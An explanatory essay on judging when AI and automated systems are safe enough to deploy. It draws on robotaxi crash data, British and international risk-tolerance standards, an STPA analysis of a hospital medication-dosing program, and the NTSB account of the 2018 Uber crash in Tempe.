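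The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* cites an estimate that a car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. By June 2026 Waymo had analysed about 435 million kilometres (270 million miles) of driving, which is less than that distance. Its software also changed over that period, so older versions drove many of those kilometres.

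A lower incident rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US automated vehicles had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But they drove 3.3 times as far in 2025, so they had about 1.9 times as many incidents. The roads may still have become safer if those miles replaced human driving.

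Public reaction matters because one severe accident can delay the technology for longer than a careful safety process would. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that a backlash could halt the industry, and said the best policy was probably somewhere between releasing early and waiting for near-perfection. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes what happened to the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car, and the car dragged her 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the accident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Cruise's conduct probably made the reaction worse, so the accident alone doesn't explain the closure.

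Staged deployment avoids much of the conflict between caution and delay. A company starts where a failure would do the least damage and expands when it has evidence for the next set of conditions. If a severe hazard appears, it stops operating in those conditions and continues elsewhere. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how California took this approach in November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

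A car that enters a freeway work zone at speed could kill several workers, and the absence of injuries so far is weak evidence of how often that would happen. Waymo could object on the basis of expected harm alone, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But most of that safety benefit continued under the ban, because service on ordinary streets kept running, with more than half a million rides a week.

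Stages help only if someone checks that the company has fixed the problem before expanding again. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes and brought the rides back gradually from late July. This time, California's restriction stays until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

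## When is the remaining risk low enough to go ahead?

Waymo evidently considered the remaining risk of its freeway rides acceptable, but California did not. NIST's stopping rule would not have resolved this disagreement, because each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

Regulators and companies mainly use four tests: they set a numerical limit, require every reasonably practicable reduction in risk, compare the system with the people or machines it replaces, or weigh its risks against its medical benefits. A system can pass one test and fail another. For example, a driverless truck might pass the comparison test because it hits fewer workers than human drivers do, but fail the "reasonably practicable" test because it lacks a cheap sensor that would prevent half of the remaining accidents.

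### Numerical limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its risk limits in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The document divides risks into three regions, using each person's annual risk of death as a guide.

| Region | Risk to a worker | Risk to a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the operator can reduce the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue |
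| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | The operator reduces the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

The upper limits protect each individual, however much everyone else would benefit. Suppose each of five night-shift workers has a 1 in 500 chance each year of being killed by a truck. HSE's limit would rule this out, even though a comparison of total costs and benefits might allow it because only one death is expected per century.

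HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the annual risk of death in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, well below the worker limit. Meeting that limit is therefore weak evidence that a company has done enough.

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard's risk with the limit separately. A worker who faces 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of death, has a total annual risk of about 1 in 1,000.

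A limit is also useful only if someone can estimate the risk. If 2,000 people work near driverless trucks for five years and the trucks kill none of them, the record shows with 95% confidence only that each person's annual risk of being killed is below about 1 in 3,300. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million would take 1,500 years with the same number of people and no deaths.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns that this figure may not be valid for very different risks, so a regulator couldn't simply apply it to a software update that makes hundreds of cars crash on one day.

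### As low as reasonably practicable

In the tolerable region, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the burden of the next measure would far outweigh its benefit. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Under that judgment, as quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), which guides Britain's rail inspectors, still uses the test.

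Suppose 2,000 people work near a company's 500 driverless trucks. The company expects 0.12 deaths a year, so each worker's annual risk of death is about 1 in 17,000, which is in the tolerable region. A second scanner on every truck would reduce the expected deaths to 0.02 a year, preventing one death over the trucks' ten-year life. The scanners cost £10,000 each, or £5 million in total.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values the prevention of a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. This is a value for small reductions in many people's risk, not a price for a particular person's life. If the scanner's cost is in the same prices, then:

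cost / benefit = £5,000,000 / £1,336,800 = 3.7

A measure fails a plain cost-benefit test if its ratio of cost to benefit is above 1. Under the gross disproportion test, the company can reject the scanners only if their ratio exceeds a "disproportion factor", which is larger for greater risks. HSE sets no single factor, but in an example with many deaths it considers a factor above 10 unlikely.

| Test | Highest cost the company must accept | Decision |
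|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit | £1.3 million | Leave the scanners off |
| Disproportion factor of 2 | £2.7 million | Leave the scanners off |
| Disproportion factor of 5 | £6.7 million | Fit the scanners |
| Disproportion factor of 10 | £13.4 million | Fit the scanners |

The company has to justify its choice of factor and count every benefit. If the scanners would also prevent five permanently disabling injuries, which HSE values at £207,200 each, the ratio falls to 2.1. With the scanners fitted, each worker would still face an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, and the company would have to consider what else it could reasonably do.

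Often the company can't use this calculation to reject a safety measure, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit argument against established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. If similar trucks normally have two scanners, these trucks need them too. HSE also expects such controls no matter how short the exposure is, so a machine needs its guard even if it runs for only a minute a day. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, the required safety integrity level can be lower when exposure is rare.

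Even under the gross disproportion test, a company may have to spend little to prevent a rare disaster. In an HSE example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but its estimated frequency is once in 100,000 years. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. If the true frequency were once in 1,000 years, the figure would be £9.3 million. A hundredfold error is quite possible for a new AI system, so there is good reason to test how the decision changes under worse assumptions, as HSE recommends.

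### Medical benefit and risk

Medical regulators can accept much higher risks when the patient has more to gain. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, the manufacturer first reduces each risk. If a remaining risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit.

This test has no fixed upper limit. An operation that kills 5% of patients can be acceptable if the disease would otherwise kill half of them, even though that risk is 50 times HSE's limit for a worker. The patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit, and can usually refuse the operation.

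The remaining risk is harder to judge for diagnostic software because its benefits and harms often fall on different patients. Suppose a program replaces doctors in reading 100,000 cancer scans. It saves 12 people by detecting their cancer earlier, but two others die because it misses tumours that the doctors would have found. It also sends an additional 900 healthy people for biopsies, three of whom have serious complications. Ten fewer deaths probably justify those harms, but the people who had needless biopsies gained nothing from them.

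Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. If doctors using the program as a second reader could save the same 12 people without the two extra deaths, a hospital would have little reason to let it work alone. Comparing the program only with doctors working unaided would leave out this option.

### Who may accept the risk

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The standard therefore relies on choosing the right person to decide. A separate departmental instruction assigns the decision by risk level:

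| Risk level | Who can accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The senior acquisition executive of the military service or agency |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who usually oversees several programmes |
| Medium or low | The programme manager |

Someone with this authority must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree, so that a programme manager with a deadline cannot accept the worst hazards alone.

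However, this arrangement depends on the risk matrix. In the earlier factory example, the matrix rated the gas leak below the robot arm even though the leak was more dangerous, so the less senior official would make the decision about the leak.

Being senior doesn't expose the official to the danger, either. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) draws on work by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. A robotaxi passenger is exposed and benefits, while a pedestrian is exposed but may not benefit directly. The company makes the decision without being physically exposed. Hansson asks whether the exposed people benefit, have a say and have all the relevant information. An outside regulator is the most practical way to give pedestrians a say.

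### How Waymo approves a release

Driverless-car companies have no agreed way to show that they are ready, as Waymo (2025) acknowledges. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the 12 criteria that Waymo uses for each new release. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
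| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; collision risk; obstructing traffic; obeying road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
| Known problems | Worst plausible severity of software bugs; management of unresolved risks |
| Live service | Monitoring, with power to suspend all or part of the service |

Some of these criteria compare the car with human drivers. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares its software with a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired person watching the conflict. For collision risk, it predicts crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with adjusted human rates. Other criteria concern whether staff have finished the required work. A risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated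 issue", which needs review, approval and a deadline.

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to go ahead. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them when a release falls short.

The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding driving in dense fog, introducing the software gradually, dividing the permitted mileage between cities and capping the total. Suppose engineers predict one serious crash per 50 million miles, but the true rate is five times as high. With a cap of 10 million miles, there would be one such crash on average before the company reviewed the release, compared with ten over 100 million miles. The cap limits the total harm from a bad prediction,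 but it doesn't reduce the risk to pedestrians on each mile driven.

Waymo doesn't add the 12 results into a single score, because it has no reliable way to combine such different risks. One poor result usually doesn't block a release, though a single event has done so in the past. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the board's judgement. Favarò and colleagues also give no numerical targets, so an outsider can see how Waymo decides but not how much risk it accepts. Waymo has staff who examine the process independently of those who run it, but they also work for Waymo, and California's freeway ban shows why a company's own approval isn't enough.

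### Is "safer than the average human" enough?

In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated driving was justified only if it promised less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept this test as a minimum but argue that a car can pass it and still be unacceptable.

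One objection is that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, writes that a car matching it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall estimated crash rates from a study that recorded more than 3,500 US drivers in their own cars:

| Driving | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 |
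| Sober | 2,010 |
| Attentive | 1,350 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 1,347 |

A car 10% safer than average would have 1,818 crashes, 35% more than the careful driver in the last row. Nearly all the difference comes from attention rather than alcohol. But these figures include low-speed bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes.

Supporters of the average-driver benchmark can reply that robotaxis replace trips by real drivers, including distracted ones. If the aim is fewer crashes overall, the average driver is the right comparison. The careful driver is a better standard for judging whether the car should have avoided a particular crash. It therefore makes sense for Waymo to use both kinds of benchmark, and Favarò and colleagues say there is no need to choose between overall statistics and behaviour in single events.

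Comparing with the average car can also hide the effect of a vehicle's other safety equipment. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic emergency braking reduces this to 80. If an automated driving feature then raises crashes by 11%, the car has about 89. It is still safer than the average car, but it would be safer with the feature switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". The comparison should therefore include human-driven cars with equally good safety equipment. The 11% comes from a study of a driver-assistance feature, so it doesn't show that driverless cars have this problem.

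A more serious objection is that harm can move from one group to another, as in the earlier example of cyclist deaths. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* gives the example of a car that keeps slightly further from trucks and closer to small cars, because hitting a small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have more of the crashes. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines an extreme case in which US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing.

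The main reply is to measure each group separately. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divides crashes into 11 types, and Waymo reports large reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This is good evidence that harm hasn't generally shifted onto people outside the car, but it can't rule out a shift onto smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or road workers.

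Automated cars can also crash in ways that people rarely do. Like the faulty update mentioned earlier, a power cut could affect many cars at once, and a fleet might repeatedly drive into floodwater or closed roadworks. Supporters rightly point out that computers also eliminate some human failures, such as drunk driving, and that delay leads to more deaths. These are good reasons to allow the cars, but they don't justify leaving a known fault in place. A company that could prevent the roadworks crashes at reasonable cost should do so even if its cars are already safer than human drivers, just as the truck company should fit a worthwhile scanner.

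Koopman proposes several minimum requirements, so that a good result on one can't make up for failure on another. The car would have to match human drivers overall, avoid reasonably avoidable crashes, obey road rules and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. This is better than relying on the average, but the last requirement can produce false alarms. If an assessor checks 20 groups and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off when none is. The assessor should choose the groups in advance and investigate an apparent increase before using it to keep a safer car off the road.

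There is no agreement on how much safer than human drivers a self-driving car should be. Goodall describes a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China, in which the risk became tolerable at 75–80% fewer crashes than human drivers and broadly acceptable at 99% fewer. Respondents were shown crash rates about a quarter of the actual US rates, which may have affected their answers. The survey suggests that a 10% improvement might not satisfy the public, but it is a weak reason not to deploy a car that is 70% safer.

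## How is safety built into planning and design, and does starting early help?

Limits and comparisons like those in the previous section apply to existing systems, and a system that fails one may need an expensive redesign. A company that starts safety work during planning, as NIST advises, hopes to avoid this. Before anyone trains a model, the company works out what the system is for, whether it needs AI, which hazards it creates and what must never happen. It then decides what each part must do to prevent those outcomes, and what evidence would show that it does.

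Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads patients' records and recommends drugs and doses. A doctor approves each recommendation, and a nurse gives the drug. One of the drugs is enoxaparin, a blood thinner cleared by the kidneys. The usual treatment dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight twice a day. For patients with severe kidney impairment, the US label cuts this to once a day because the drug can build up and cause dangerous bleeding. The dosing rule is real, but the hospital and its figures are invented.

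### From purpose to evidence

The hospital first defines the program's purpose and operating conditions. It might limit the program to adults on general wards and 40 listed drugs, and exclude intensive care, where a patient's kidneys can fail within hours. NIST also asks organisations, under the map function of its framework, to document what users will expect, the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output.

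According to NIST, the initial decisions include whether an AI solution is needed. For enoxaparin, a patient's weight, kidney function and reason for treatment largely determine the dose, so an ordinary program can look it up in an approved table. A language model could still help by reading doctors' notes, which might mention a bleeding ulcer that appears nowhere else in the record. The hospital could use the model for the notes and the table for the doses. A company that sells AI models has little reason to suggest this, so the buyer should raise it.

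Next, the team lists the hazards, such as a patient receiving more of a drug than their body can clear, or going without a drug they need. Ward staff should take part, because a nurse may know that many of the patient weights in the records are guesses. The team then turns each hazard into a safety goal, such as "no patient receives an excessive dose of enoxaparin because of the program's advice". Engineers can choose how to meet the goal. They divide it into requirements for the data, the model and the surrounding system, and decide how to check each one.

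| Part | Requirement | Planned evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The test records include patients whose kidneys failed suddenly as well as those with long-standing disease | A count of each group before training starts |
| Model | It recommends an excessive dose for fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with severe kidney impairment | About 3,000 test cases without an error |
| Surrounding system | It shows no dose unless it has a recent kidney result | Tests with old, missing and mislabelled results |

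Planning what evidence will be needed can change the design. The hospital needs about 3,000 error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it treats 300 such patients a year, it would need ten years to collect those cases itself. It could use records from other hospitals, or it could use the table to set the dose, since engineers can test every row of a table. If the hospital found this out only after buying the model, it would be tempted to lower the requirement instead.

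Ready-made tests are unlikely to fill the gap. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, with fixed ways of triggering them. Just five tested well-documented weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. A hospital will have to write its own test to find out what happens when a kidney result is three days old.

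Teams sometimes have to return to an earlier step. For example, a safety requirement may make the program too slow to be useful, so the team has to reconsider the program's purpose. For this reason, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the whole life cycle, including changes after release.

### Tracing an unsafe action with STPA

Many methods of hazard analysis start by assuming that a part has broken and work out what would happen next. In the hospital, a patient could die without anything breaking. The laboratory reports a normal kidney result on Monday, and the patient's kidneys fail on Wednesday. On Thursday the program correctly reads the latest result, which is still Monday's, and recommends the full dose. The recommendation matches the record, so the doctor approves it.

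System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how accidents of this kind could happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets it out in *Engineering a Safer World*. The method treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or system gives instructions, receives information about the results and adjusts the next instruction. An accident can happen when that information is wrong or late, even if every part works as designed.

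The analysts first define the harm and the hazards, and then draw the control structure. In the hospital, the program advises the doctor, the doctor instructs the nurse and the nurse treats the patient. Information returns through blood tests, nurses' observations and the patient's record. The analysts then take each instruction or piece of advice and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

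| How the advice could be unsafe | Example with enoxaparin |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't give it when the patient needs it | It doesn't recommend stopping the drug when the patient starts to bleed |
| The program gives it when it is dangerous | It recommends two injections a day for a patient with severe kidney impairment |
| The timing or order is wrong | It recommends restarting the drug too soon after surgery |
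| It ends too soon or continues too long | It keeps recommending the drug after the treatment should have ended |

For each unsafe action, the analysts look for causes throughout the control structure. The program might recommend two injections a day because the kidney result is old, because it misreads the units, or because the training data contained few patients with kidney failure. It might also recommend the right dose while the ordering screen keeps yesterday's dose. Leveson's method includes causes that develop over time, such as doctors checking the advice carefully at first but approving it automatically after a few months.

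The analysts can now trace the old kidney result all the way from the harm to a design requirement:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient bleeds to death |
| Hazard | The patient receives more enoxaparin than their kidneys can clear |
| Unsafe action | The program recommends two injections a day despite severe kidney impairment |
| Cause | The latest result is three days old, and the kidneys have failed since |
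| Requirement | The program shows no dose unless the blood sample is less than 24 hours old |
| Test | Engineers try samples that are 23 and 25 hours old, and a record with no sample |

This requirement creates a new risk, because a patient with a clot in the lung needs a blood thinner quickly and a program that shows no dose could delay treatment. A team that looked only for overdoses would miss this risk. To limit the delay, the analysts also require the program to alert a pharmacist at once and the pharmacist to decide on the first dose within 30 minutes.

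STPA doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will occur, so it can't rank hazards by expected harm. It can also take an enormous amount of work. With 40 drugs, ten groups of patients and four ways an action can be unsafe, the hospital has 1,600 combinations to consider. To limit the work, the team can screen all 1,600 quickly, trace the causes of those that could kill or disable someone, and analyze those that could cause a mild rash in less detail. The quality of the result still depends on what the team knows. A team that doesn't know the laboratory closes early on Sundays won't list that as a cause.

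### Remove the hazard, add safeguards, then warn

Once engineers know the hazards, they choose measures in an order of preference. They remove the hazard if they can, add safeguards against what remains, and rely on warnings and training last. MIL-STD-882E and ISO 14971 both contain versions of this order. In the hospital, it might look like this:

| Preference | Measure | What could still go wrong |
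|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The approved table sets the dose, and the model never does | The record contains the wrong weight |
| Add a safeguard | Pharmacy software blocks any dose above the patient's limit | The software loses its link to the laboratory |
| Warn and train | The screen shows a warning, and doctors learn about the model's weaknesses | A tired doctor clicks past the warning |

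Measures that don't rely on someone paying attention rank higher in the order. Suppose the model would recommend 100 excessive doses a year. If doctors act on a warning half the time, 50 of these doses get through. If the pharmacy software misses one excessive dose in 100, one gets through. If the table sets the dose, the model can't make this mistake.

Safeguards need more upkeep than this comparison suggests. HSE's *Control systems* classes everything a safety function needs to work as safety-related, including utilities. The hospital would have to maintain and test the pharmacy's link to the laboratory as carefully as the blocking software, and decide what happens during a power cut.

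The order isn't absolute, because removing one hazard can create another. The hospital could stop using enoxaparin for patients with kidney impairment and give them unfractionated heparin, an older blood thinner that depends much less on the kidneys. But that drug requires frequent blood tests and can also cause serious bleeding. A block on high doses could hurt the rare patient who needs one, so a senior pharmacist should be able to override it. Warnings are still useful alongside stronger measures, because they can help a doctor understand why the software blocked an order.

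### Limiting the injury when the model is wrong

No amount of early analysis will find every way a trained model can go wrong, but designers can limit the harm from a wrong answer without knowing its cause.

One way to build safety into a design is to restrict the model's authority. If a hospital's program can recommend a week of twice-daily enoxaparin in one step, a single error can affect 14 injections. If it can recommend only the next injection, someone has a chance to notice the error before the patient gets another. However, the doctor must then approve more recommendations and may check each one less carefully.

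Physical limits work in a similar way. The 100-kilogram delivery robot has 98 joules of kinetic energy at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, but only 24.5 at half that speed. The lower speed makes a collision less harmful whether the detector missed someone because of low sun, a dirty lens or a gap in its training data. A fixed limit on each dose likewise makes errors in the medication program less harmful, whatever their cause.

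Independent checks can stop a dangerous action before it happens. Feng and colleagues point out that text filters, which many developers use to make language models safer, are not enough for robots, because an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. An example is "put the tray on the bed" when a patient is lying there. They recommend also checking each proposed action against physical limits before the robot carries it out. Like the dermatologist's separate opinion, the check should use its own information. For example, a pharmacist should open the laboratory's record instead of reading the program's summary.

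A system also needs a safe fallback for when it can't continue. The warehouse truck can stop, but the medication program can't just stop, because missing a dose will harm some patients. Its fallback is the procedure the hospital used before the program, which works only if enough pharmacists still know it. Feng and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults, then measuring how often a fallback succeeds and how long it takes.

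Finally, a person may be able to step in, but this is a safeguard only if the person notices the problem, understands it, has time to act and has a control that works. A pharmacist who must approve 120 recommendations an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is not enough to open the record and check the kidney results. Someone supervising a car has far less time to react.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

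On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, reconstructed the seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

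| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" or vehicle, alternating | The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It again predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" | It planned to steer around her |
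| 1.2 | Bicycle | It recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, and the software reported no faults. The car hit her because of decisions Uber had made about pedestrians, braking and the human operator.

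Uber's designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crossing. The software could predict such a movement only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber already had the information it needed to correct this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings, and their training used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Checking a written list of operating conditions against the operators' experience would have shown that the software did not account for these people. STPA could also have exposed the discarded positions if analysts had looked for reasons the car might fail to brake for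 a person in its path.

Uber's engineers set the braking rules because they worried that a false alarm would make the car brake violently. The software therefore waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would not use it just to soften the impact. The concern about false alarms was reasonable, since other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in about 18 months, although NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

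The limits on braking mattered as much as the delay. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a simple calculation, braking without any delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later let the braking increase four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. This would lower the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 80% to 27%, according to Monfort and Mueller's formula for an average pedestrian.

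An early hazard analysis would have listed two unsafe actions, braking when the road is clear and failing to brake when someone is in the way. The second is far more severe because it can kill, while unnecessary braking at city speeds usually damages a bumper. That comparison doesn't settle how sensitive the brakes should be, but it makes it hard to justify a rule that prevents the car from braking when braking would make a crash less severe.

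Uber relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software couldn't. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew from two people to one, after adding a tablet that made events easier to record. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to decide which system's braking command should take priority.

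This left the operator as the only independent safeguard. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

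People tend to stop paying attention when a machine seems to be working well. Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber occasionally checked video recordings, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. A team that treated the operator as a safety function would have estimated how often operators failed in that role, and the recordings were a warning that they failed fairly often. But Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

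Uber resumed testing nine months later, with two people in each car, a camera that detects when the driver looks away, and a top speed of 25 mph. It had worked with Volvo to solve the radar and braking problems, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, and this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

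Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It is much easier to choose the right analysis after an accident than before it. Even so, someone at Uber knew about each of the problems before the crash: the people crossing the road, the phone violations and the disabled brakes. An early analysis would have had to combine that knowledge, and someone with the authority to delay testing would have had to act on it.

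### Where accidents begin

One accident can show how early work might have helped, but not how often it does. The best-known figures come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a study of failures in industrial control systems, which run machinery or shut it down when something goes wrong. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, HSE assigned each of 34 incidents to the phase in which its primary cause arose. The percentages imply these numbers of incidents:

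| Phase | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |

Specifications state what a system must do, and inadequate ones caused more incidents than problems in any other phase. About 65% of the incidents, including those caused during installation, had their primary cause before the equipment entered service. This supports early work on requirements, because engineers can build exactly what a bad specification describes and the system can still pass its tests.

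The sample is only 34 incidents, though, so even if they were randomly selected, the true share for specifications could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995, before control systems used modern machine learning, although HSE considers its lessons still valid. Hindsight probably inflates the share too, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of something the specification should have included.

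Seven of the incidents in the table followed later changes, which work before launch could not have covered because nobody had planned them yet. Such changes may matter more for an AI system that receives a new model every few months than they did for the industrial equipment of the 1990s.

Research in other industries also attributes many accidents to design. Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), in *The contribution of design to accidents*, attributed roughly half of the accidents they examined, in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, to design. A study by the Experimental Centre of Eurocontrol, the European air navigation agency, traced more than half of aviation accidents to design deficiencies, though this study may be part of the same research. Defense Daily's *Study: Design Shortcomings Play A Prominent Role in Accidents* contrasts this finding with an estimate by the aircraft maker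 Boeing, which examined 230 accidents and considered better design an appropriate way to prevent only 20% of them.

The two aviation figures measure different things. A badly placed switch may be the root cause of an accident, even though training pilots to check it is the quickest remedy for aircraft already in service. Boeing also had a commercial reason to attribute fewer accidents to design. The figures also depend on the definition of "design", since a broad one can include almost any accident in which a different machine would have protected people from a mistake.

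These studies show that many accidents begin in design, but they do not show that more design work would have prevented them. The engineers may have done a thorough analysis and still missed the problem. A proper test would compare the number of injuries from similar projects that did different amounts of early safety work. That would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies tend to do the most analysis on their most dangerous products.

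### Are problems cheaper to fix early?

A second reason engineers often give for starting early is that mistakes cost far more to correct later. A widely copied chart, based on large software projects of the 1970s, shows the cost rising about a hundredfold before the product reaches its customers. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested this claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014.

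Developers on these projects logged their working time and recorded when each mistake entered the software and when someone removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of mistakes it removed. The median times, in minutes, were:

| Origin of the mistake | Removed in the first review | Removed when combining parts | Removed when testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
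| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Late fixes usually took somewhat longer, but far less than a hundred times as long. The method may even overstate the difference, because when a long test finds only two mistakes, each appears to take a long time to fix. Only one comparison showed an increase large and consistent enough to pass the researchers' statistical tests. In that comparison, mistakes from the planning phase took 24 minutes to remove when developers tested individual units of code, compared with 8 minutes in an early review.

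Delay may still make mistakes take longer to fix, despite the lack of other significant differences. Requirements mistakes took 2.5 times as long to remove when developers were combining parts as in the first review, but individual times varied too much for a clear result. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 126 minutes during whole-system testing, three times the figure for the first review.

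The projects were also unlike many systems that could injure people. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. All used the Team Software Process, a method that includes frequent early reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Fifteen projects involved medical devices, but the researchers had too few projects of any one kind to analyse separately. They also did not consider how severe each mistake was, and their data stop before delivery.

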